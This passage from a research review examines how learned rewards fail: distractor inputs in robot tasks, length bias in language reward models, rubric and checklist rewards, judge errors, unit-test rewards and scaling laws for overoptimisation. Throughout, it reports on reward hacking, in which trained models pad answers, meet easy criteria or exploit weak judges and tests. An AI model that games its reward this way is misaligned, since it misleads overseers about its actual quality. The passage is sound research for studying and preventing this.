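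High test accuracy did not guarantee a good policy. In experiments with simulated labelling errors, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%. In the feeding task, a reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect labels on the training runs (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the behaviour that the resulting policies produced (0.164 against 0.130).

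### When the missing input is the important one

Too few inputs can be just as damaging. In another version of the feeding task in the same study, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model but left in the distance between spoon and mouth. Success fell from 97% to 4%, as the robot brought the spoon close to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without any information about the food, so only the reward model needed that information. The 97% is well above the 60% in the main experiment, so results vary considerably between set-ups.

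The right raw inputs may not be enough for a reward model to learn the right reward, as the scratching task shows. A scratch requires the tool to touch the right spot, to move a minimum distance from its last point of contact, and to press no harder than a set limit. The reward model received all the measurements needed to check these conditions but never learned to combine them. More data, a larger network, perfect labels and the removal of distractors all failed to help. Performance improved sharply when Tien and colleagues added one input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched. The network then no longer had to discover a complicated rule, although the input added no new information about the world.

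A larger network was a poor substitute for such an input. Only the feeding task with the largest dataset improved steadily as the network grew. In one comparison, the larger of two networks was closer to the true reward on the training runs (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the behaviour that training produced (0.707 against 0.598).

### Teaching a robot the missing feature

If neural networks struggle to discover high-level features, a person can teach those features directly. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) developed a way to do this in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, using a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. When the arm passes over a laptop, the person pushes the arm aside. The robot checks whether its existing features can explain the push. If they can't, it asks the person for what Bobu and colleagues call feature traces.

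To give a trace, the person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is weak. The feature should decrease throughout the trace, so any two states form a comparison. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, gives 741 comparisons, and ten such traces give about 7,400. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula with feature values in place of rewards. The robot then adds the new feature to its reward with a starting weight of zero and uses the original push to adjust that weight.

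Bobu and colleagues tested the method in three tasks. In each, the robot lacked one feature: distance to the laptop, height above the table, or distance to a person. It already had one relevant feature, along with the tilt of the cup, which was irrelevant. For comparison, they trained a network on full demonstrations of the task, giving it the same known features plus 27 raw position measurements. The demonstrations contained more data points than the traces did.

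Across 10,000 arm positions, the learned rewards with taught features had a lower error at every amount of data tested (p < 0.0001), and the error kept falling as the number of traces grew. Extra demonstrations brought no consistent improvement. When the arm planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, the rewards with taught features also led to paths with a higher true reward (p = 0.0001).

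Both methods had access to the missing information, so the advantage came from the kind of data. A demonstration mixes all the features together and stays near good behaviour, while a trace isolates one feature and passes through both good states and bad ones, such as the space right above the laptop.

In a further study, 12 people used a mouse to teach features in a simulator. Their features were less precise than an expert's, but rewards built on them still had lower error than the network trained on an expert's demonstrations. All 12 had a technical background. Bobu and colleagues told them which features to teach, so the study doesn't show whether people can identify missing features themselves.

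The benefit depends on how good the taught features are. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer follow-up by the same team, tested rewards built entirely from one, two or three taught features. When the only feature was height above the table, demonstrations alone worked equally well. When an expert taught two or three features, the robot behaved better than with demonstrations alone (p = 0.0097). When the 12 people in the simulator taught them, the advantage was no longer reliable, because the reward combined the errors in several features.

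Even this method needed someone to choose its raw inputs. Bobu and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to train on the arm's positions and orientations together. The two correlated in misleading ways, so they gave the network either positions or orientations, depending on the feature.

### Letting a language model choose the inputs

A language model can supply some of the common sense people use to decide what matters. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ALGAE, a system that uses GPT-4o to add features to a robot's reward one at a time. ALGAE gives the language model a person's demonstration and the robot's current best attempt, and prompts it to name the single feature that best explains the difference. The language model writes code to compute that feature, and the robot learns new weights from the demonstrations.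 The cycle repeats until the robot's behaviour is close enough to the demonstration.

Peng and colleagues compared this with a reward learned from all the raw inputs and one that used every feature the language model could propose at once. They tested each reward after moving either the robot's goal or the relevant object. The table shows the average regret over seven simulated tasks, on a scale where 0 is the best available path and 1 is the worst.

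| Inputs to the learned reward | Regret, goal moved | Regret, object moved |
|---|---|---|
| Features added one at a time | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| All proposed features at once | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| All raw inputs | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| None (random path) | 0.53 | 0.55 |

When the learned reward used all the raw inputs, it did no better than choosing a path at random, even though those inputs contained everything relevant. The features proposed all at once did better, but many were irrelevant, and they roughly doubled the regret. The one-at-a-time method had some help because it used the true features to decide when to stop, whereas in real use a person would have to decide.

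The designer can also keep all the inputs and discourage the reward model from using the irrelevant ones. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, had a language model read an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and mark which of 19 inputs mattered. During training, they added random noise to each of the other inputs and penalised the reward model whenever its output changed:

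training loss = error in explaining the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when irrelevant inputs change

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. On a real robot arm, this method gave 44.8% less regret than a reward model that received the instruction but no marks. With perfect marks, which Hwang and colleagues derived from the true reward, the reduction was 59.4%. In simulation, the unmarked model needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to reach comparable accuracy. The regret test was fairly easy because the robot only chose among recorded paths and couldn't search for new ones that exploited an error in the learned reward.

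Deleting the unmarked inputs worked well with perfect marks but poorly with the language model's marks. The reward model can't use a deleted input even if the demonstrations show that it matters, but it can still use a penalized input when the evidence is strong. The marks were least reliable when the instructions were vague. With clear instructions, the language model marked every relevant input, and about a fifth of the inputs it marked were irrelevant. With instructions like "Stay away", it missed 9% of the relevant inputs, and nearly half of those it marked were irrelevant.

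### The length cue in language reward models

Answer length is a well-known distractor for language reward models. People tend to prefer longer answers, so length helps predict their choices, and a policy can then raise its score by padding. *ODIN* (2024) measured the effect on conversations where people preferred the longer answer in 66% of test pairs. An ordinary reward model picked the preferred answer 86.8% of the time when that answer was the longer one, but only 39.3% when it was the shorter one.

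A designer can't remove length from the input of a reward model that receives the whole answer. ODIN instead gives the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, whose sum has to predict people's choices. Training pushes the length score to correlate with length as strongly as possible, and the quality score to correlate with it as weakly as possible. The designer then discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score alone. The distractor is useful during learning because the length score absorbs the part of people's choices that length explains.

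The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while overall accuracy dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When the preferred answer was shorter, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, still below chance. Even so, eight students who compared answers of similar length preferred those from policies trained with ODIN to those from policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

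ODIN works only for a distractor that the designer has identified. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that most earlier methods share this limit and handle one bias at a time. Newer methods try to remove distractors that the designer hasn't identified. *RRM* (2024) adds artificial training pairs that help the reward model distinguish qualities that depend on the prompt from those that don't. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal parts, and reports scores that vary much less with length and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of truth).

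In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) also create new training pairs. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on just one of them. This trains the reward model to respond to that quality. Other pairs combine two answers with an unrelated question and are labelled as ties. Since neither answer is relevant, the reward model learns not to favour one for its length or style. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning.

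Accuracy on such a test can hide a new problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on length. As they strengthened the penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word pieces) and scores on a multiple-choice test held steady. But accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty was responsible. A likely reason is that shorter answers leave out expressions of doubt, and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident.

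They also re-examined a published correction for length. Across five reward models, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but only by balancing errors across the whole test set. Among answers to the same prompt, after the correction, the four strongest models favoured shorter answers on general instructions, and all five favoured longer ones on school mathematics.

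Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts reliance to another distractor or removes too much, even if the testers know the true reward. In their proof, changing only the reference policy can produce each of these outcomes with the same reward, correction and test data. Developers therefore have to train or select a policy with the corrected reward, then check its true performance and its other features, such as confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had succeeded without side effects.

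### Separating a cause from its correlates

An added input is most valuable when it affects the true reward and no other input can replace it. A learned reward with no information about the food must give two feeding runs with the same arm movements the same score, even if one spills everything, however many comparisons it is trained on. A distractor may partly substitute for the missing input, but only as long as the two stay correlated during optimisation.

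A learned reward can still misuse a causal input if the training data don't show how that input affects the true reward. In the feeding task, removing the distractors made little difference because the main error involved a causal input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Nearly all training runs approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon towards the back of the head looked like progress. The learned reward therefore kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and went behind the head. A few runs with the spoon behind the head would have been more informative than thousands of additional approaches from the front.

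Preference data alone often can't show which of two correlated inputs is the cause, so the successful methods use outside knowledge. Bobu and colleagues get it from a person who varies one feature at a time, and Srivastava and colleagues get it from a language model that rewrites one quality at a time. This knowledge can be wrong, and Peng and colleagues warn that their method works only when the language model's assumptions match what the user wants.

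A few well-chosen comparisons can distinguish the true reward from a faulty one. In the example of the spinning arm, ordinary pairs could not separate the true reward x from the faulty ½x + ½z. Suppose a person instead compares a run that reaches the target with one that spins. The probability that the person prefers reaching is 99% under the true reward and 27% under the faulty one. If the person chooses reaching in five such comparisons, the evidence favours the true reward by nearly 700 to 1. Designers rarely know in advance which strange behaviour to show, which is a good reason to collect new preferences on whatever the current policy does, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do.

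## Do more rubric criteria or scores make better rewards for language models?

Srivastava and colleagues had a language model list the qualities that matter for a question, then used the list to train a reward model. A developer can also score answers directly against such a list, called a rubric. A rubric is a set of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet. A new criterion adds a scored term to the reward but no new input, because the judge already receives the whole answer.

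### From rubric to reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained language models this way on questions in medicine and science. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria. The two essential ones are using the right dosing formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. Three others, such as explaining why doctors start with a partial dose, are important, and one is optional. The last covers the pitfall of failing to warn about the risk of overcorrection, so an answer meets it by giving that warning.

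The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9, so the weights in this rubric add up to 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the recommended dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that gives only the right formula and dose scores 2/5.3, or 0.38.

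During training, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge scores them all. The GRPO algorithm then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If all 16 answers meet a criterion, or none does, it adds the same amount to every score and leaves the comparison unchanged. A new criterion therefore affects training only where the model's answers differ on it. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents, drops criteria from the reward when nearly every answer in a group passes them. Its fixed list of 21 criteria includes some that the untrained model rarely failed. It failed "uses allowed tools only" in 2.8% of runs, compared with 81.8% for "protects secret values".

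### Rubrics against a single score

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with a simpler reward, in which the same judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. In relative terms, rubrics raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

Much of the gain came from the information in the rubrics. The table shows HealthBench scores from a follow-up experiment.

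| What the judge received with each answer | Score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a language model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone provided about two-thirds of the improvement from the worst reward to the best. In all three rubric runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. This worked better than the weighted average in the main experiments, so a rubric seems to help largely by specifying what the judge should look for. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as conciseness, did worse than rubrics for individual prompts because it missed what each prompt required.

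*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared more kinds of reward. For each of 130,000 user instructions, a language model wrote a checklist of weighted yes-or-no questions. A judge scored two answers on every item, with help from small programs for items such as required keywords. The model being trained learned to prefer the answer with the higher weighted average. In the table, FollowBench and InFoBench test how fully a model follows detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval (here adjusted for length) compare its answers with GPT-4's.

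| Source of the reward | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.6 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Judge, one overall score | 81.5 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge, four fixed scores | 80.8 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| ArmoRM, a mixture of learned scores | 81.2 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Skywork, a single learned score | 79.4 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Judge with a checklist | 84.4 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

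Only the checklist improved all four results. Its comparison with a single overall score is the best controlled, because both rewards used the same judge and nearly the same instructions. Four fixed scores (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty) beat a single score on three of the four tests, but the judge also used a different rating scale for them. ArmoRM, which gives several scores, was no better overall than Skywork, which gives one. Skywork predicted people's preferences on hard conversations, safety and reasoning more accurately than the checklist did, but the model trained with it followed instructions less well.

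Rubrics help less when a program can check the final answer. In *ARCO*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions that require several searches, and Gunjal and colleagues' method did worse than rewarding only correct answers in five of six settings. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) reports the opposite on reasoning questions. The model there rarely answered correctly, which is when partial credit is most useful. Rewarding only correct answers gave so many zeros that most groups of answers contained nothing to learn from.

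### Does a longer rubric help?

Gunjal and colleagues also tested removing parts of their rubrics. Training with the full rubrics led to a HealthBench score of 37.2%, compared with 34.9% for the essential criteria alone. Because the two sets differed in both the number and the kind of criteria, this 2.3-point gain can't be attributed to the number of criteria. Removing the pitfall criteria from the full rubrics made no difference, and removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%.

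Tian and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of length. Their reward model writes a few criteria for each step the agent takes, scores the step on each one and averages the scores. They tried one, three, five, seven and nine criteria per step. Three worked best, with 42.8% of answers exactly right, and the longer lists consisted largely of near-duplicates. Duplicates change the weights. If five of nine criteria check whether the agent searched for the right person, that requirement gets five-ninths of the weight. The longer lists therefore didn't simply add more correct criteria to the short ones.

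In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) had a language model research each question before writing a rubric for it, then varied the rubric's size without changing the training set-up. Larger rubrics helped unevenly on research tasks, and the smallest ones worked best on expert reasoning. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), generating 20 rubrics per item instead of one raised a judge's accuracy at predicting people's preferences between images from 69.8% to 74.4%. This accuracy doesn't measure what a model learns from the judge.

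None of these studies varies rubric length alone. To isolate its effect, researchers could start with a long list of distinct, correct criteria, train separate models on random subsets of different sizes, and score all the models with the same independent judge.

### Errors by the judge

Every added criterion also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these mistakes from gaps in the rubric itself. They trained the same model with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference in score came from the judging.

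With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. The share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

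The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer covered only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated. In the other 29%, it accepted a related but different point.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether credit depends on content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. With GPT-4o-mini, the required content accounted for less than a fifth of the criterion's reward in these answers, and the rest went to generic text. With such a judge, adding criteria to a rubric may not provide much more guidance.

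### Gaps in the rubric

Better judging doesn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the frontier judges to compare answers from before and after training in the strong-judge medical run. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the same judges preferred the base model on 78.4% when they compared the answers without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

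The rubrics mostly rewarded adding content. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, accounted for 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check for errors or unwanted content accounted for only 8.6%, partly because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it can go wrong. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

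This resembles the shift of effort towards measured tasks in the economic models above. But the evidence is correlational, with one training run per setting, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether more weight on errors would have prevented the decline. The stronger judge reduced the decline in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

### When easy criteria outweigh a critical one

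*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of the same problem to adding up the criteria. With a sum, a model can make up for missing a critical point by meeting several easy ones. Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a fever, and the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Three concern urgency, including the critical one, which is to tell the parent to seek urgent care. Four concern care at home, and three follow-up.

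| Answer | Criteria added up | Groups that must hold together | Zero if the critical point is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all the urgency and follow-up criteria, none on home care | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Misses urgent care and one follow-up criterion | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Misses only urgent care | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |

In the second column, a group earns its combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it, so meeting one easy criterion earns nothing if the answer misses another. Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria, and the answer has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of the first three. Ensuring that it meets the fourth then adds half as much expected reward as it would if the weights were summed. If each chance is 90%, it adds nearly three times as much. Grouping therefore encourages the model to complete a part of the task that it has almost finished.

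In the experiments behind this argument, a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on medical rubrics. Its answers were scored against HealthBench's detailed criteria, which resemble the training rubrics, and against separate criteria written by practising clinicians and not used in training. The clinicians' criteria are used to judge whether an answer gets the decision right for the particular user, for example whether it clearly states an emergency referral. The table lists this score as "appropriateness", averaged over three runs.

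| Reward | Detailed criteria | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Added up with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Added up, with half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers and new weights made almost no difference. A test on the untrained model's answers helps explain why. Under the summed reward, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, but deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

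All-or-nothing groups may not be necessary, since a version that gave partial credit within each group did about as well, and so did a single overall rating. None of these rewards is a sum of scores given to each criterion in isolation.

All the trained models in the table still scored well below the untrained one on appropriateness. A high score in one group of criteria can offset a low score in another, as the last answer about the baby shows, and adding material still raised the reward. Results varied by field. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for rewritten groups. In writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points even when the reward simply added up the criteria.

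Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, go further and score an answer zero if it clearly fails any essential criterion. Their method raised the average score of a model that works with images by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewarding only correct final answers. It also uses programs to check individual criteria wherever possible, so the rule about essential criteria may explain only part of the gain. A drawback of the rule is that if every answer in a group fails, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

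Compensation also complicates the usual advice on writing criteria. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) recommends splitting any criterion that contains "and" into separate checks. This helps prevent the error that Mahmoud and colleagues found most often, in which a judge accepts an answer that meets only part of a criterion. But *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns that confidently wrong answers can earn partial credit, and recommends using the smallest unit that is still meaningful. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) adds that small judges may need more precise criteria than large ones. One way to reconcile this advice is to check each part separately but give credit only when all the parts pass.

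### Why random omission can help

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that leaving out criteria at random can make a rubric harder to exploit. At each training step, they removed a random share of each rubric's criteria, keeping at least three, and scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. They evaluated the model on the full rubric.

They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge gave gold scores on a different benchmark. With the full rubric, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the training judge's score stayed high. Dropping half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. Peak scores hardly differed, so the benefit was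 mostly a smaller decline afterwards. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria made the average over those steps half a point lower than with the full rubric.

This is not evidence for permanently shorter rubrics, because under dropout every criterion can still count and the model can't tell in advance which ones will. Averaged over the random choices, an answer's lead over its group is proportional to its lead under the full rubric, but dropout makes some leads less reliable than others. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points because of a single heavy criterion, and another leads by 4 because it is one point better on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the first lead disappears half the time, and the second disappears entirely only one time in sixteen. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less steady reward than a broadly better answer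 does. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

Permanently cutting criteria would work differently, because the model could neglect the deleted qualities without losing reward. Under dropout, some individual criteria also never count, since most prompts come up only once or twice in 600 steps. But similar criteria recur across prompts, so no kind of quality disappears from the reward. The main experiments don't include the natural control, a rubric that permanently loses half its criteria. The result for 60% suggests that too few criteria at a time can't cover all aspects of quality.

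Dropout works less well when criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each with a 50% chance removes the requirement only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping whole groups, which removes the requirement 50% of the time. This raised gold scores further in both fields and at every model size. A long, repetitive rubric therefore gives the model a more stable target to exploit than its length suggests.

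### Negative and adaptive criteria

If most of a rubric's weight rewards adding content, one remedy is to penalise bad content. Mahmoud and colleagues' formula allows criteria with negative weights and gives credit for avoiding the faults they describe. With weights of 5, 3 and −2, an answer scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7, if it meets only the first criterion and avoids the fault. A blank answer also avoids the fault and scores 0.2, so negative criteria can't replace positive ones.

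Results for negative criteria are mixed. Gunjal and colleagues' pitfalls had no measurable effect, possibly because the language model that wrote them did not predict the mistakes the trained model would make. "Scoring Higher, Answering Worse" gives its groups failure clauses, which cancel a whole group's credit if, say, the answer delays urgent care. Removing these clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5. A failure clause is harder to offset than an ordinary penalty, because nothing else in the group can restore the credit.

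Viswanathan and colleagues found that in early runs, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. They then added a broad criterion to every checklist, at the maximum weight, that requires the answer to address the request directly, leave out irrelevant material and suit the context.

Criteria can also change during training, as the model's mistakes change. An agent that once failed to search may later search for the wrong person. Tian and colleagues' reward model writes new criteria for each step and continues to learn alongside the agent. When they used the same three criteria for every step instead, their larger model's share of exact answers on one test fell from 42.8% to 38.0%, which was lower than the 39.8% they got with no written criteria.

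Fan and Yoon adapt both the weights and the wording of the rubric's criteria. After each stage of training, they raise the weight of the kinds of criteria that the model fails more often than average, within limits that stop a minor point from outweighing a vital one. They then revise unclear criteria, and keep a revision only if it brings the judge closer to reference judgements on held-out cases without changing the original requirement. Their method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test on medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 points compared with a fixed judge and rubric. The method also requires evidence for each credit and adds a reward for answers that contain the relevant facts, so adaptation alone may not explain the gain.

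Changing the weights of rubric criteria automatically can make the reward worse. Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ most. Its late gold score was 27.0, below the unaltered rubric's 28.2, perhaps because the model is learning to exploit those criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) had more success with a related idea in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. They treat the whole pattern of verdicts as evidence of one underlying quality, much as a statistician estimates a student's ability from test answers, and gained 2.8 to 5.6 points on the harder criteria. The two results don't contradict each other, because success on rubric criteria is a different measure from a stronger judge's score on another benchmark.

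### Combining several reward models

Before rubrics became common, developers often combined a few separate scores. If the scores are simply added, a high score can make up for a low one, as with rubric criteria. An answer rated 9 for helpfulness and 2 for safety gets the same total as one rated 6 and 5.

In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed a way to limit this, which *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes and adapts to a single reward model. The developer first maximises the reward and uses a gold score to find the level beyond which more reward stops helping. A second round of training then aims for that level while keeping the model close to its starting point. Exceeding the target brings no benefit, so a high score on one measure can't make up for a low score on another. However, finding the target requires some independent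 measure of the true reward.

A successor, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), maximises one main reward and sets minimum levels for the others. With a safety minimum of 5, the answer rated 9 for helpfulness and 2 for safety would fall short despite its helpfulness. In practice the minimum applies to the model's average, so some individual answers may still fall below it. The designer chooses thresholds instead of relative weights, and thresholds may be easier to justify when the designer can say what counts as safe enough.

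An ensemble also uses several scores, but they all estimate the same thing. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is an early example. If a developer trains several reward models and uses the lowest of their scores, an answer's reward is too high only if every model overestimates it. This reduces the severe overestimates that Buckman and colleagues warn about. It doesn't fill a gap in the reward, because if every model ignores factual errors, the lowest score won't penalize them either.

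An additional score can also be redundant. *DR Tulu* (2025) trained a research assistant with rubrics that changed during training and a separate reward for citations. The average result was 61.2 when the citation reward was removed halfway through training and 60.6 when it was kept. This small difference gives no reason to think that the citation reward was needed.

### Test suites as rewards

In code training, unit tests serve as a more objective rubric. Each test runs the program on one input and checks the output. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares two ways to combine the results. A pass-rate reward is the share of tests passed, much like a sum of criteria. A binary reward gives credit only if the program passes every test, treating the tests as one large group.

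More tests generally make it easier to recognise correct code. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025) varied the number of tests that language models generated and found that more tests consistently improved the choice among programs, especially on hard problems. But the programs were already written, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model trains against the tests.

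Test quality is crucial in training. When *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) trained a model on data that included problems with weak tests, which let incorrect programs pass, accuracy on held-out problems suddenly dropped midway through training. When the data instead included problems whose tests might be wrong, some of which even the official solution failed, the model stopped improving at a lower level, probably because it had learned to discard correct methods.

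Under a binary reward, adding tests makes one of these errors less likely and the other more likely. Suppose each test independently has a 5% chance of catching a certain faulty program and a 1% chance of being wrong. With 10 tests, the faulty program passes 60% of the time, and all the tests are right 90% of the time. With 100 tests, the faulty program passes only 0.6% of the time, but all the tests are right only 37% of the time. On the other 63% of problems, a correct program can fail a wrong test and earn nothing. A pass-rate reward would barely penalise a correct program for failing one wrong test, but it would also give the faulty program about 95% of the full reward.

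*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that counting passed tests usually works because wrong tests rarely favour wrong programs, but it can fail when the tests are inaccurate or the problem is ambiguous. To guard against inaccurate tests, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) checks new tests against programs already known to be correct. Some generated tests exposed many faulty programs with very little computation, while others were too slow or used inputs outside the problem's specification. The method first removes the tests that correct programs fail most often, and discards the problem if it would have to remove too many.

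## How does the strength of the optimiser change the answer?

Some of the rubric-trained models in the last section improved at first and got worse only with further training, and several of Pan and colleagues' faulty rewards did harm only once the networks were large enough to exploit them. How much harm a flawed proxy does therefore depends on how hard the system optimises it. Researchers have measured this most closely in language models.

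### How gold scores rise and fall

Most later work builds on an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the language model's gold score, which is the score the 6-billion-parameter model gave its answers.

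They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, in which the proxy picks one of n answers. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score, measured from its starting level, closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles both values.

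Suppose two proxies both have α = 1, but β is 0.25 for the first and 0.125 for the second. At d = 0.5, their gold scores are 0.44 and 0.47. At d = 4, the first proxy's gold score has fallen back to 0, while the second's is at its peak of 2. The benefit of a better proxy therefore grows from very small to large as optimisation gets heavier.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They found that β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. More data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons brought a substantial improvement, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same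 KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given KL divergence, though this may depend on the training settings.

All the proxies in this experiment received the whole answer, so the results concern flexibility and data, not added inputs or terms. Gao and colleagues suggest that β mostly reflects situations outside the training data, where a proxy ignores something relevant, and they compare this to the missing attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The experiment also leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want.

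### What later work added

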